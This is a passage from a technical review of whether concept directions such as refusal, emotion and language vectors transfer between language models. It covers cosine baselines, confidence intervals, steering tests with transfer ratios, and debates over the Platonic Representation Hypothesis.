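(0.46 − 0.21) / (0.72 − 0.21) = 0.25 / 0.51 ≈ 0.49

This fraction is a convenient summary, not a percentage of shared meaning. The models share a refusal-specific component, but noise alone does not explain the remaining difference. An imperfect map could explain it, and a second training run of model A would show how much the map usually loses.

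### Uncertainty over concepts and over models

The result for refusal describes one concept. Suppose the researcher repeats the comparison for ten concepts and, for each, subtracts the baseline for other concepts from the matched cosine. The differences, again invented, are 0.25, 0.31, 0.12, 0.28, 0.05, 0.22, 0.18, 0.34, 0.09 and 0.16. Their mean is 0.20 and their standard deviation is 0.097, so the standard error is 0.097/√10 = 0.031. The 95% confidence interval is

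0.20 ± 2.26 × 0.031, or 0.13 to 0.27

where 2.26 comes from the t distribution for ten values. The interval treats the concepts as independent draws from a larger set. If several are near-duplicates, such as refusal, toxicity and harmfulness, it is too narrow.

It also covers only models A and B. Adding three more models makes ten pairs, and the table gives each pair's average difference over the ten concepts.

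| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| B | | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| C | | | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| D | | | | 0.16 |

The mean is again 0.20, and treating the ten pairs as independent gives an interval of 0.15 to 0.25. But each model appears in four pairs, so anything unusual about one model affects all four. Here every pair with model E is low, and the calculation counts these as four separate results even though one unusual feature of E may explain them all. Xing and colleagues give the same warning about their 210 pairs, which come from only 21 sets of emotion directions.

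A simple remedy, the jackknife, leaves out one model at a time. Without A, B, C, D and E in turn, the mean over the remaining six pairs is 0.19, 0.21, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.25. The squared deviations of these values from 0.20 sum to 0.0040. For five models, the standard error is √(4/5 × 0.0040) = 0.057, and the 95% interval is

0.20 ± 2.78 × 0.057, or 0.04 to 0.36

This interval is three times as wide as the one for ten independent pairs. Adding concepts would not narrow it much, because the uncertainty comes from having only five models. To account for uncertainty from both concepts and models, the researcher can repeatedly resample the two together, with replacement, and recompute the mean each time, leaving out pairs of a model with itself.

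Kim and Han's anchor cosines show how much one model can change an average. The cosines average 0.79 over the six pairs without Gemma and 0.19 over the four pairs with it, which gives 0.55 over all ten. Leaving out Gemma raises the average to 0.79. Leaving out any other model would lower it to 0.49 if every pair's cosine equaled its group's average.

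## Testing whether a transferred direction changes behaviour

A mapped direction can be close to the target model's native direction and still have little effect as a steering vector. To test its effect, a researcher adds it to the target model's activations during text generation and compares the output with three other runs on the same prompts: one with the native direction, one with a random direction of the same length, and one with no steering.

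### Four runs and two scores

Let S be a score for the concept, such as the share of replies that a classifier marks as positive. The transfer ratio is

transfer ratio = (S_mapped − S_none) / (S_native − S_none)

The ratio is 1 if the mapped direction works as well as the native one, 0 if it does nothing, and negative if it moves the score the wrong way. It can't be computed without a native run, which the crosscoder test with persona vectors lacks. The formula doesn't include the random direction, but that direction's effect should be close to zero. If it isn't, adding any vector of that size changes the score, and the ratio provides little evidence about the concept.

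A second score has to cover damage to the text. Strong steering in any direction eventually makes a model repeat itself or write nonsense, and a classifier may still count the nonsense as positive. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, measure the side effect on neutral sentences. After each sentence, they compare the model's probabilities for the next token t without steering, p₀, and with steering, p₁:

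K = average over sentences of Σ p₀(t) ln(p₀(t) / p₁(t))

The sum runs over all tokens, and K is 0 if steering changes nothing. If only two tokens were possible and steering moved their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4, K would be 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. Sadeghi and Becker fix one value of K for each model and concept, and measure each direction's effect at the steering strength that produces that value.

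The following invented example shows why this matters. Without steering, 40% of the replies are positive.

| Strength | Native direction | Mapped direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54% (K = 0.03) | 47% (K = 0.01) | 40% (K = 0.01) |
| 0.10 | 70% (K = 0.10) | 55% (K = 0.05) | 41% (K = 0.04) |
| 0.15 | 79% (K = 0.24) | 64% (K = 0.10) | 41% (K = 0.10) |
| 0.20 | 74% (K = 0.60) | 70% (K = 0.21) | 43% (K = 0.22) |

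At a strength of 0.10, the transfer ratio is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5, but the mapped direction also disturbs the model less than the native one does. If both disturb it equally, with K at 0.10, the mapped direction has a strength of 0.15 and the ratio is (64 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.8. At a strength of 0.20, the native direction scores lower than at 0.15 because the text has started to break down, so a test at 0.20 alone would give a ratio of 0.88 and make the mapped direction look better than it is.

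K covers only neutral text, so two directions with the same K can still harm performance on the task to different degrees, as Sadeghi and Becker point out. It also covers only one token after each sentence. A model that starts repeating itself halfway through a long reply could still have a low K, so the replies need a fluency score too.

### Why each model needs its own strength

Activation sizes differ greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activations vary among texts with the same label, and found an average variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. The typical spread (the square root of the variance) is therefore more than 600 times as large in Gemma. A vector long enough to noticeably change Llama's output would have no visible effect in Gemma, while one scaled for Gemma would make Llama's output incoherent. The map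 may correct for part of this difference, but ridge regression also shrinks the vectors it maps.

The usual remedy is to scale the vector to length 1 and make the strength a fraction of the activation's own length:

h + a‖h‖w

Here w is the unit vector and a is the fraction. This removes the difference in units, but models also differ in how strongly they respond to a change of the same relative size. Xing and colleagues used a = 0.5 for their main vision-language models and only 0.1 for Gemma-3. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) searched for the strength at which a direction best reduced unsafe behaviour. It found 0.25 for Ministral-3-8B and 4 for Llama-3.1-8B, although it had already scaled the steps to each model's activations.

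Researchers should choose the steering strength on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. If a researcher tries nine strengths and reports the best, noise alone will usually produce a small gain, and a weak direction benefits from this more than a strong one. Bonás and colleagues chose the strength on 17 scenarios and tested it on 40 others. They ruled out any strength that lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by more than five percentage points. The mapped and native directions need separate searches, because their best strengths in the same model may differ.

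### Exchanging vectors between versions of one model

The simplest test uses models that share starting weights, since a vector can move from one to the other without a map. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) exchanged vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between such models. They trained these vectors with reinforcement learning instead of computing them as differences of means. They froze a model's weights, added an adjustable vector after every layer, and tuned the vectors until the model solved more problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% from training all the weights.

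They then inserted one version's vectors into another version of the same model. The table shows the transfer ratio, which is the gain from the inserted vectors divided by the gain from the recipient's own vectors.

| Recipient | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from mathematics version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | own | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.94 | own | 0.31 |
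| Qwen2.5-1.5B mathematics | 0.36 | 0.21 | own |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | own | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.55 | own | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B mathematics | 0.32 | 0.05 | own |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | own | 0.28 | none available |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0.74 | own | none available |

Thirteen of the 14 exchanges helped, but the average ratio was only 0.37. In the other exchange, the mathematics version's vectors made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse at mathematics. So a transferred vector often loses most of its effect even when the models share coordinates. A ratio of 0.4 between model families would be no worse than this average, even though those transfers also rely on an imperfect map.

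In all three groups, the base model's vectors worked better in the instruct version than the instruct version's vectors did in the base model. Part of this difference could come from how the ratio is calculated. A base model's own vectors might add 20 points, while the instruct version's add only 5 because it is already better at following the task. A borrowed vector that adds 4 points to either model would then have a ratio of 0.2 in the base model and 0.8 in the instruct version. Publishing the raw gains next to the ratios makes such cases visible.

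The gains may also have little to do with reasoning. Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The exchanged vectors covered all layers and presumably do more than this, but making a good opening word more likely could help any closely related model.

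The measured gain also depends on the baseline. The unsteered model's 14.3% accuracy comes from sampling, where the model picks its next token at random according to the probabilities. When it always chose the most likely token instead, its accuracy was 24.8%. So 10.5 of the 28.6 points gained are available without any vector, and part of a borrowed vector's ratio could come from making the recipient's choices less random. An unsteered run without sampling would reveal this effect, which a random vector of the same length would miss.

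### Emotion vectors between vision-language models

Xing and colleagues tested steering between separately trained models, using the emotion directions and rotations described in the previous section. The source model was Ministral-3 and the target was Qwen3-VL, each with about 8 billion parameters. They added a vector at every token position that represented part of a face image. They then measured how much the log-probability of the matching emotion word rose, and how much the log-probabilities of the words for the other five emotions changed on average.

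| Vector added to Qwen3-VL | Cosine with the native vector | Change for the matching emotion | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 1 | +4.96 | 1 |
| Ministral-3, no map | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Ministral-3, rotation fitted on ordinary photographs | 0.47 | +3.33 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3, rotation fitted on neutral faces | 0.70 | +4.11 | 0.83 |

The mapped vectors also lowered the other five emotions, as the native ones did (by 1.43 on average), and subtracting the vectors reversed the pattern. Random vectors of equal length had almost no effect. Neither rotation was fitted on the emotion vectors or their labels, so the transfer could not result from fitting the map to them. This makes the experiment one of the cleanest demonstrations that a concept direction can work in another developer's model.

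The ratios are similar to those for single facts in *Plato's Key* (0.61 to 0.81 between families) and fall within the range for Kim and Han's anchor method (0.45 to 0.98).

The researchers also averaged the aligned vectors of three models and transferred the result to Gemma-3, which was not one of the three. These consensus vectors steered both the 12-billion and the 27-billion-parameter versions, although the two differ in width and depth. Averaging vectors from several models may even work better than using a single source, because errors specific to one model partly cancel.

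This test has two limitations. First, it scores the probability of a single word, which is more sensitive than a count of changed replies, so we can't tell from the change of 4.11 how often the model would give a different answer. Such a count is available for the native vectors, which changed Qwen3-VL's emotion label on 47% of the images in a second dataset and its judgement of the person's gender on only 2%. Second, all rows in the table use the same steering strength, half the average activation length. This is strong steering, and Xing and colleagues illustrate its effect on fluency with sample continuations rather than a score like K.

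### From small models to large ones

If a vector from a small model can steer a large one, researchers can do the labelling and extraction on the small model, which takes less compute. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fits linear maps between language models and reports that vectors transferred this way can steer the larger model. It also reports that a map remains useful for concepts it was not fitted on. This second result matters more for the question of transfer, because memorisation of the fitted concepts cannot explain it.

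A weaker model can steer a stronger one because the vector only has to point towards the concept, and the stronger model generates the text. For example, a small model may recognise formal writing well enough to yield a good direction for it, even if it writes poor formal prose itself.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, give a theoretical reason to expect such transfers. They assume that models trained on the same data with the same tokeniser draw on one universal space of features, and that each model keeps only part of it. Leaving out constants, let u be a text's position in the universal space, and let P_S and P_T be the matrices that give the source and target activations:

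h_S = P_S u and h_T = P_T u

The map from source to target is then A = P_T P_S⁺, where the pseudoinverse P_S⁺ recovers as much of u as possible from the source activation.

A map between models cannot recover information that the source model does not represent. Suppose the universal space has three dimensions, the large model represents all of them, and the small model represents only the first two. A concept that lies along (0, 1, 1) appears in the small model as (0, 1), and the map takes it to (0, 1, 0) in the large model. The cosine between this mapped direction and the true one is 1/√2, or about 0.71. On this account, small-to-large transfer should work for concepts that the small model represents in full and get worse for finer distinctions that only the large model represents.

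Bello and colleagues tested the hypothesis using affine maps between models of different sizes in one family, and concluded that the maps can preserve steering behaviour. In their example, a dog vector mapped from Gemma-2B made Gemma-9B continue an unrelated text with a dog-catcher, fleas and an obedience trial. The hypothesis applies only to models that share a tokeniser and training data, so it does not cover transfer between Llama and Qwen.

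Bonás and colleagues cite *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that learned maps can carry safety interventions from smaller models to larger ones. Bonás and colleagues extend this to unsafe tool calls, in which a model calls outside software to carry out a harmful request. They fitted a ridge map on harmless requests only, for one pair of models in each of three families.

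The mapped directions reduced unsafe calls by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 35.15 points in Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen3.5-27B made no unsafe calls on the prompts used to choose a steering strength, so there was nothing to reduce. Random directions changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.63 points, and accuracy on ordinary tool use barely changed. The mapped directions did better than native ones in some tests and worse in others, so Bonás and colleagues claim no general advantage for either.

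A large effect needs checking against controls. In one of their tests on Llama-3.1-70B, a direction built from shuffled labels had a stronger effect than the mapped direction. Shuffled labels contain no information about which requests led to unsafe calls, but the resulting vector is still a weighted sum of real activations, so it lies where the activations vary. Random directions mostly do not, which makes them an easier control to beat. The score was also uncertain, since the reduction in Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 12.38 to 38.62 points depending on which language model judged the replies.

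### Languages that transfer and languages that don't

The clearest failures come from a test within a single model family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction for each of 20 European languages from Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B. Each direction was the average activation on text in that language minus the average on English text. Steering with it should make the model answer an English prompt in that language. They tested each direction on 163 prompts and counted the replies in the right language, which the model almost never gave without steering.

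They transferred the vectors both ways between the models, using affine maps fitted on web text. To set the strength, they ran text in the desired language through the target model, measured the average activation along the mapped vector, and moved every activation to that value. This is a sensible way to choose the strength, but it removes much of the practical benefit of transfer, because the same text would be enough to extract a direction from the target model itself.

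| Language | 2B, native | 2B, mapped from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, mapped from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Spanish | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| French | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Swedish | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Greek | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Danish | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Hungarian | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Czech | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
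| Latvian | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The German vector transferred almost perfectly both ways. The Czech vector did not transfer at all, although the native vector produced Czech replies to 42% of the prompts in the small model and 55% in the large one. Most languages either kept nearly all of the effect or lost nearly all of it, which the averages don't show.

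Some of the native scores in the 9B model look wrong. Its own French vector produced French only 9% of the time, while the vector from the smaller model did so 69% of the time. The ten languages with native scores of 0.17 or less are consecutive when sorted by language code, from Finnish (fi) to Romanian (ro). They have little else in common, and most of them steered well in the 2B model, so a fault in one batch of runs seems more likely than all ten being hard to steer in the 9B model. The mapped vectors kept about 70% (0.22 / 0.32) of the native effect in the 9B model over all 20 languages, but only about 35% when these ten are excluded.

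Chen and colleagues note that transfer works better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. This may be because the two models represent common languages alike and rare ones differently, or because the maps were themselves fitted on OpenWebText. A map fitted on plenty of German and hardly any Czech would fail on Czech even if both models represented it alike. The transferred probes in the same study somewhat support the second explanation, since in a pair of Pythia models they worked on most datasets but not on those for identifying languages and computer code. Refitting the maps on text with equal amounts of each language would separate the two explanations.

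The measure may also exaggerate the trend. It limits the transfer ratio to values between 0 and 1, and it counts 0/0 as 0. Latvian and Lithuanian in the 9B model therefore count as complete failures of transfer, although the native vectors had no effect either.

Vectors for following instructions, such as a required format, transferred less well than those for languages. Between the chat versions of the two Gemma models, a mapped vector sometimes matched the native one but never beat it, and transfer from the small model to the large one was generally weak. Chen and colleagues suspect the chat template is the cause. They extracted these vectors at the last token of the prompt, which follows special template tokens that never occur in ordinary web text, so the map could not learn them. Some vectors also came from only about ten pairs of examples and were probably noisy even before transfer.

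They also looked at how individual features from sparse autoencoders transfer, mainly between two sizes of GPT-2. To sort the features, they had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. Features that stayed active in all versions, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural, and the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features varied more, with many among both the best and the worst at transferring. Most of the concepts that people want to steer, from sentiment to sycophancy, are semantic, so success with one concept is weak evidence that another will transfer.

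### Weak transfer between families

Steering vectors seem to transfer less well than probes when mapped between model families. Sadeghi and Becker's mapped probes for truthfulness and sentiment, described earlier, kept at least 81% of the native performance above chance in all 12 combinations of source, target and concept. In 11 of the 12, the mapped difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the probe kept of its performance. But by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine of the 12 combinations were inconclusive.

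Some of this gap probably arises because probes and steering are measured on different scales. Suppose a native probe gives the two groups of texts bell-shaped scores whose means are three standard deviations apart, for an AUROC of about 0.98. If the mapped probe separates them by half as much, its AUROC is still about 0.86, so it keeps roughly 74% of the native probe's performance above chance. A steering vector that loses half its effect keeps only 50%. The ratios for probes and steering are therefore not directly comparable.

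The ratio for steering also depends on how strongly the native vector steers. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found native directions, partway between the probe and the difference of means, that steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference of means. A transfer ratio of 0.8 measured against the difference of means would fall to between 0.51 and 0.63 if measured against one of these directions. The advantage shrank or disappeared when they extracted the directions from texts that matched the steering prompts, so the stricter baseline may not be fairer.

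A weak native baseline causes the opposite problem. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal from the same year, *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, which covered all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Mapped vectors had the intended effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for native vectors and a baseline of 65.7%. If that baseline is the unsteered model, the mapped vectors added 5.3 points and the native ones 2.3, for a transfer ratio above 2. But the ratio is meaningless because neither kind of vector had much effect. The mapped vectors' advantage over the native ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and choosing the best steering strength for each pair could account for part of both gains.

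### Does the cosine predict the effect?

A simple approximation shows how cosine and behaviour are related. For weak steering, the change in a behavioural score is roughly proportional to g · v, where v is the steering vector and g is a vector that describes how the score responds to small changes in each coordinate. Let v be the native direction and u the mapped one, both of length 1, with cosine c. Then u = cv + √(1 − c²) w, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to v, and

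transfer ratio = (g · u) / (g · v) = c + √(1 − c²) × (g · w) / (g · v)

The ratio equals the cosine only if the model's behaviour does not respond to w. If w also promotes the behaviour, the ratio is higher than the cosine. If w suppresses it, the ratio is lower and can be negative.

When Xing and colleagues transferred vectors from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL, the ratio was higher than the cosine with both maps (0.67 versus 0.47 with one, 0.83 versus 0.70 with the other). The better-aligned vectors steered better, but the cosine underestimated the effect. The gap between cosine and steering effect was much larger for vectors extracted from stories. Within one model, their cosines with vectors extracted from images were only 0.15 to 0.31, yet both kinds steered the interpretation of faces about equally well.

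One of their experiments suggests why. They split each of Qwen3-VL's vectors into a part inside a subspace shared by all the models and a remainder outside it. The shared part steered slightly better than the whole vector, and the remainder had very little effect. The average cosine between a vector and its shared part was about 0.6. Two unit vectors with the same shared part, of length 0.6, and unrelated remainders would have a cosine of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but nearly identical effects, so their transfer ratio could be close to 1. This would account for much of the low similarity.

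The cosine also can't account for effects that depend on which model is the source, because it is the same in either order. When Sinii and colleagues exchanged vectors, the 1.5B base model's vectors had a ratio of 0.94 in the instruct version, while the instruct version's vectors had a ratio of 0.38 in the base model. The approximation can account for this difference because each model has its own g. For example, two versions of a model could have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. If the first version has g = (1, −0.5), its own vector has an effect of 1 and the borrowed one has an effect of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the ratio is 0.2. If the second has g = (1, 1), its own vector has an effect of 1.4 and the borrowed one has an effect of 1, so the ratio is 0.71.

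Unequal native gains could explain some of the asymmetry, as in the earlier example with 20 and 5 points. But they cannot turn a gain into a loss, so they don't explain why the mathematics version's vectors harmed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (−0.34). Vectors moved the other way had almost no effect (0.05). Chen and colleagues found a similar imbalance between models of different sizes. For Greek, vectors kept 56% of their effect from Gemma-2 9B to 2B but only 5% from 2B to 9B. These vectors passed through a different map in each direction, so in this case the cosines could also differ by direction.

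Other measures of alignment have not predicted steering effects any better. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, the map's accuracy was almost unrelated to the share of answers it corrected. A plain neural network was worse than MATCHA at matching activations but slightly better at transferring a steering effect.

The cosine is more useful for comparisons within one model. Bonás and colleagues extracted directions from prompts in five languages and applied each to the other four. In all three of their smaller models, transfer was strongest between Portuguese and Spanish, whose directions were the most alike (cosines of 0.83 to 0.95), and weakest for English and Hindi, whose directions were the least alike (0.41 to 0.82). This pattern did not hold across models. Ministral-3-8B had the most similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.90, but the smallest effects, partly because anything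 beyond weak steering harmed its ordinary performance. A researcher can use cosines to decide which of several vectors to try first in a given model, but not to predict how much any of them will change its behaviour.

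## What matching or orthogonal directions would show

A cosine comparison and a steering test together have four possible outcomes, each with several explanations. In the table, a cosine is high if it is well above the baseline for other concepts, and behaviour transfers if the mapped direction moves the target model's score in the intended direction.

| Mapped cosine | Does behaviour transfer? | Explanations that remain | Observations that would separate them |
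|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | The models arrived at the same structure separately. They learned from the same text or the same teacher model. The prompts contain an artefact that both models represent. | Repeat the test with a second dataset built in another way, and with models that share neither text nor teacher. |
| High | No | The target's behaviour doesn't depend on this direction. The strength is wrong. The mapped vector lacks a small component that drives the behaviour. | Steer with the native direction at several strengths, then add the missing component to the mapped one. |
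| Near zero | Yes | Later layers treat the two vectors alike. The vectors are different parts of a concept with several dimensions. The native direction is noise. The effect has little to do with the concept. | Compare the changes the two vectors cause a few layers later. Check split-half reliability. Steer with vectors built from shuffled labels. |
| Near zero | No | The layer or the map is wrong. One direction is noise. The concept follows a curve. The target represents the concept differently or not at all. | Scan neighbouring layers, send a concept known to transfer through the same map, and train a probe in the target. |

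Kim and Han's gender bias direction had a high cosine similarity but did not transfer. Mistral's native direction had no consistent effect either, so the failure is only weak evidence against the mapping.

A change in behaviour also needs a control before it counts as transfer of the concept. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* steered four deliberately misaligned models with directions mapped from one another. Six of the 12 source-target pairs showed a substantial reduction in the unwanted behaviour, by 13 to 46 cases out of 115. But the mapped directions failed every test of whether the effect was specific to them, whereas each model's own direction passed.

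### What could produce a match

Prompt artefacts are the easiest explanation to test. If refusal directions from one dataset match across models, a researcher can compare model A's direction from that dataset with model B's direction from a second dataset that has different topics and phrasing. An artefact found in only one of the datasets cannot raise the cosine similarity between these two directions.

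Overlapping training data is harder to exclude as an explanation, because most developers collect much of the same web text. The best evidence that it isn't the full explanation is that a rotation aligned the representations of Zhou and colleagues' small monolingual models, which shared almost no training text. Models can apparently develop similar representations without training on the same sentences, although these texts still described the same world.

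Distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, could make two models' directions match even if the models didn't converge independently. Two students of one teacher may resemble each other because both resemble the teacher. Text written by one model can also enter another's training data unintentionally. Pairs of models trained before such text was common would be a useful control.

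### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper describes each network by its kernel, the table of dot products between its vectors for different inputs. Two networks are aligned if their kernels are similar, so the hypothesis is about relations among inputs, not single directions.

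Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark matched one another more closely in which images were neighbours. They also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions, and found that better language models matched the vision models more closely. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that means strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment.

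"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models may come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models can get closer to an optimal representation, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world of discrete events, where every event has exactly one image and one caption. A contrastive learner is a network trained to tell inputs that occur close together from random pairs. At its optimum, its vectors satisfy

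f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. Because events, images and captions correspond one to one, the probabilities are the same for two images as for their captions. An image model and a text model therefore learn the same kernel, up to the constant.

The squared distance between two vectors is f(a) · f(a) + f(b) · f(b) − 2 f(a) · f(b), and c cancels in this sum, so all distances are the same in both models. One set of vectors is therefore a rotated and shifted copy of the other, and a rotation would map every concept direction from one model to the other without error.

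Real observations lose information. Huh and colleagues note that words can't fully convey a solar eclipse and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They tested captions of varying detail and found that more detailed captions aligned better with the images. They also limit their argument to models that have to perform well on many tasks.

### Criticism and replies

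The main criticism comes from Gröger and colleagues, who found, as described earlier, that most of the trend in global measures disappears after correcting for model width and the search over layers. After correction, models still match in which items are close to each other, but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

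*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that even the original study found only a very weak trend with CKA, a global measure. It adds that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, since a representation also depends on the inputs used to measure it.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* questions how to interpret the contrast between local and global results. Neighbour scores and CKA differ in scale, but neighbour scores also compare which items are neighbours, whereas CKA compares the sizes of similarities. The contrast alone can't show which of these differences explains the results.

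*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that more capable language models align better with vision models, including among newer models, provided the captions are clean and informative. But alignment between separately trained vision and language models remains far below alignment between models of the same kind.

These findings can all be true together. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) orders measures of alignment by strength and notes that two models can meet one criterion but fail a stronger one. Having similar neighbours in two models does not guarantee that their concept directions match, because a map that stretches some axes can change the angles that cosine measures while leaving most neighbours in place.

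A match between two models also doesn't show that models in general are converging. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that a common structure exists from the claims that it is growing, that it is accurate and that it reflects the fundamental structure of reality. A high cosine similarity between the refusal directions in Llama and Qwen supports only the first claim, and only for refusal. Testing whether the common structure is growing would require the same comparison across models of increasing capability.

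### Agreement does not settle what a direction means

Even if directions from two models really match, their label may be wrong. Suppose all the harmful requests in a dataset are also unusual, and both models represent "harmful or unusual" along one direction. The two directions would match, both would separate the harmful test texts from the harmless ones, and both might cause refusals. But "harmfulness" would be the wrong label, because the directions would also respond to harmless requests that are unusual.

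If either of two causes can produce a signal, the signal alone doesn't show whether it represents one specific cause or "either one". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises it against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and argues that even when models agree, a further criterion is needed to determine what their representations are about. Texts that separate the candidate meanings, such as odd but harmless requests and ordinary but harmful ones, can provide that criterion, whereas adding more models can't if they were all given the same ambiguous contrast.

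Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* checked labels in another way, using 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. It broke each steering vector down into features from a sparse autoencoder and looked for the feature that matched the vector's concept among the top 20. The search succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, the two common ways of finding a concept in a model, can therefore locate it in almost entirely different places. The result doesn't prove that the vectors lack their concepts, because a missing or badly labelled feature could also make the search fail.

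### Orthogonal vectors with the same effect

A cosine near zero is just as easy to misread, because orthogonal directions can have the same effect on a model's output. Suppose a model's activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and the rest of the model uses only their sum. Adding either v = (1, 0) or w = (0, 1) raises the sum by 1, so the output is the same in both cases, although the cosine between v and w is 0. If v were the mapped direction and w the native one, the transfer ratio would be 1.

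The two vectors differ by w − v = (−1, 1), which leaves the sum unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each token score for a small change in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Since v₀ can have any length, infinitely many vectors act like v.

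The proof holds only for small changes, where the response is roughly linear. J also varies between prompts, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may change the output on another. Exact equivalence on every prompt is therefore a strong assumption for a real model.

Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The average difference in trait scores was 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which the researchers consider negligible because it is below 0.2.

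Their measurements of token scores are less favourable. A perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector changed Qwen's token scores 85 to 105% as much as steering did, and Llama's 54 to 84% as much. The models responded to the perpendicular vector, but mostly in ways the trait classifiers didn't detect.

The paper emphasises that adding a perpendicular vector had less effect than replacing the steering vector with a random one. In Qwen, the first effect was 0.67 to 0.73 times the second. Simple geometry predicts a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, even if the model responds equally to every direction, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding that perpendicular vector. In Llama the ratio was 0.47 to 0.68, which is somewhat better evidence that direction matters.

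They also compared each difference-of-means vector with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores under the two vectors differed little. However, this comparison measures only the gap between the two steered versions, so two vectors that both fail to steer would also show little difference.

A more direct test would compare the changes that two orthogonal vectors cause several layers later. If later layers merge the vectors' effects, these changes should have a high cosine similarity. If the changes remain orthogonal, the vectors more likely produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

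### Concepts with more than one dimension

Two orthogonal directions can also belong to the same concept. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes truth with sets of two to five perpendicular vectors instead of a single vector. In a Qwen2.5 model, the first vector in each set had a cosine between −0.16 and 0.18 with the difference of means, and the others had cosines of almost exactly 0. Cosines that close to 0 can't be chance in a space of this size, so the fitting method presumably forces them. The results show that a search for truth directions can return vectors almost unrelated to the difference of means, though the near-zero cosines don't show how the model itself splits its representation of truth.

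When a model represents a concept along a curve, the direction a researcher finds depends on which examples they compare. Suppose a model places the 12 months evenly around a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). Subtracting July from January gives the direction (2, 0), and subtracting October from April gives (0, 2). These directions are orthogonal, though both come from the same circle. A researcher who took one direction from each of two models with identical circles might wrongly conclude that the models represent the time of year differently.

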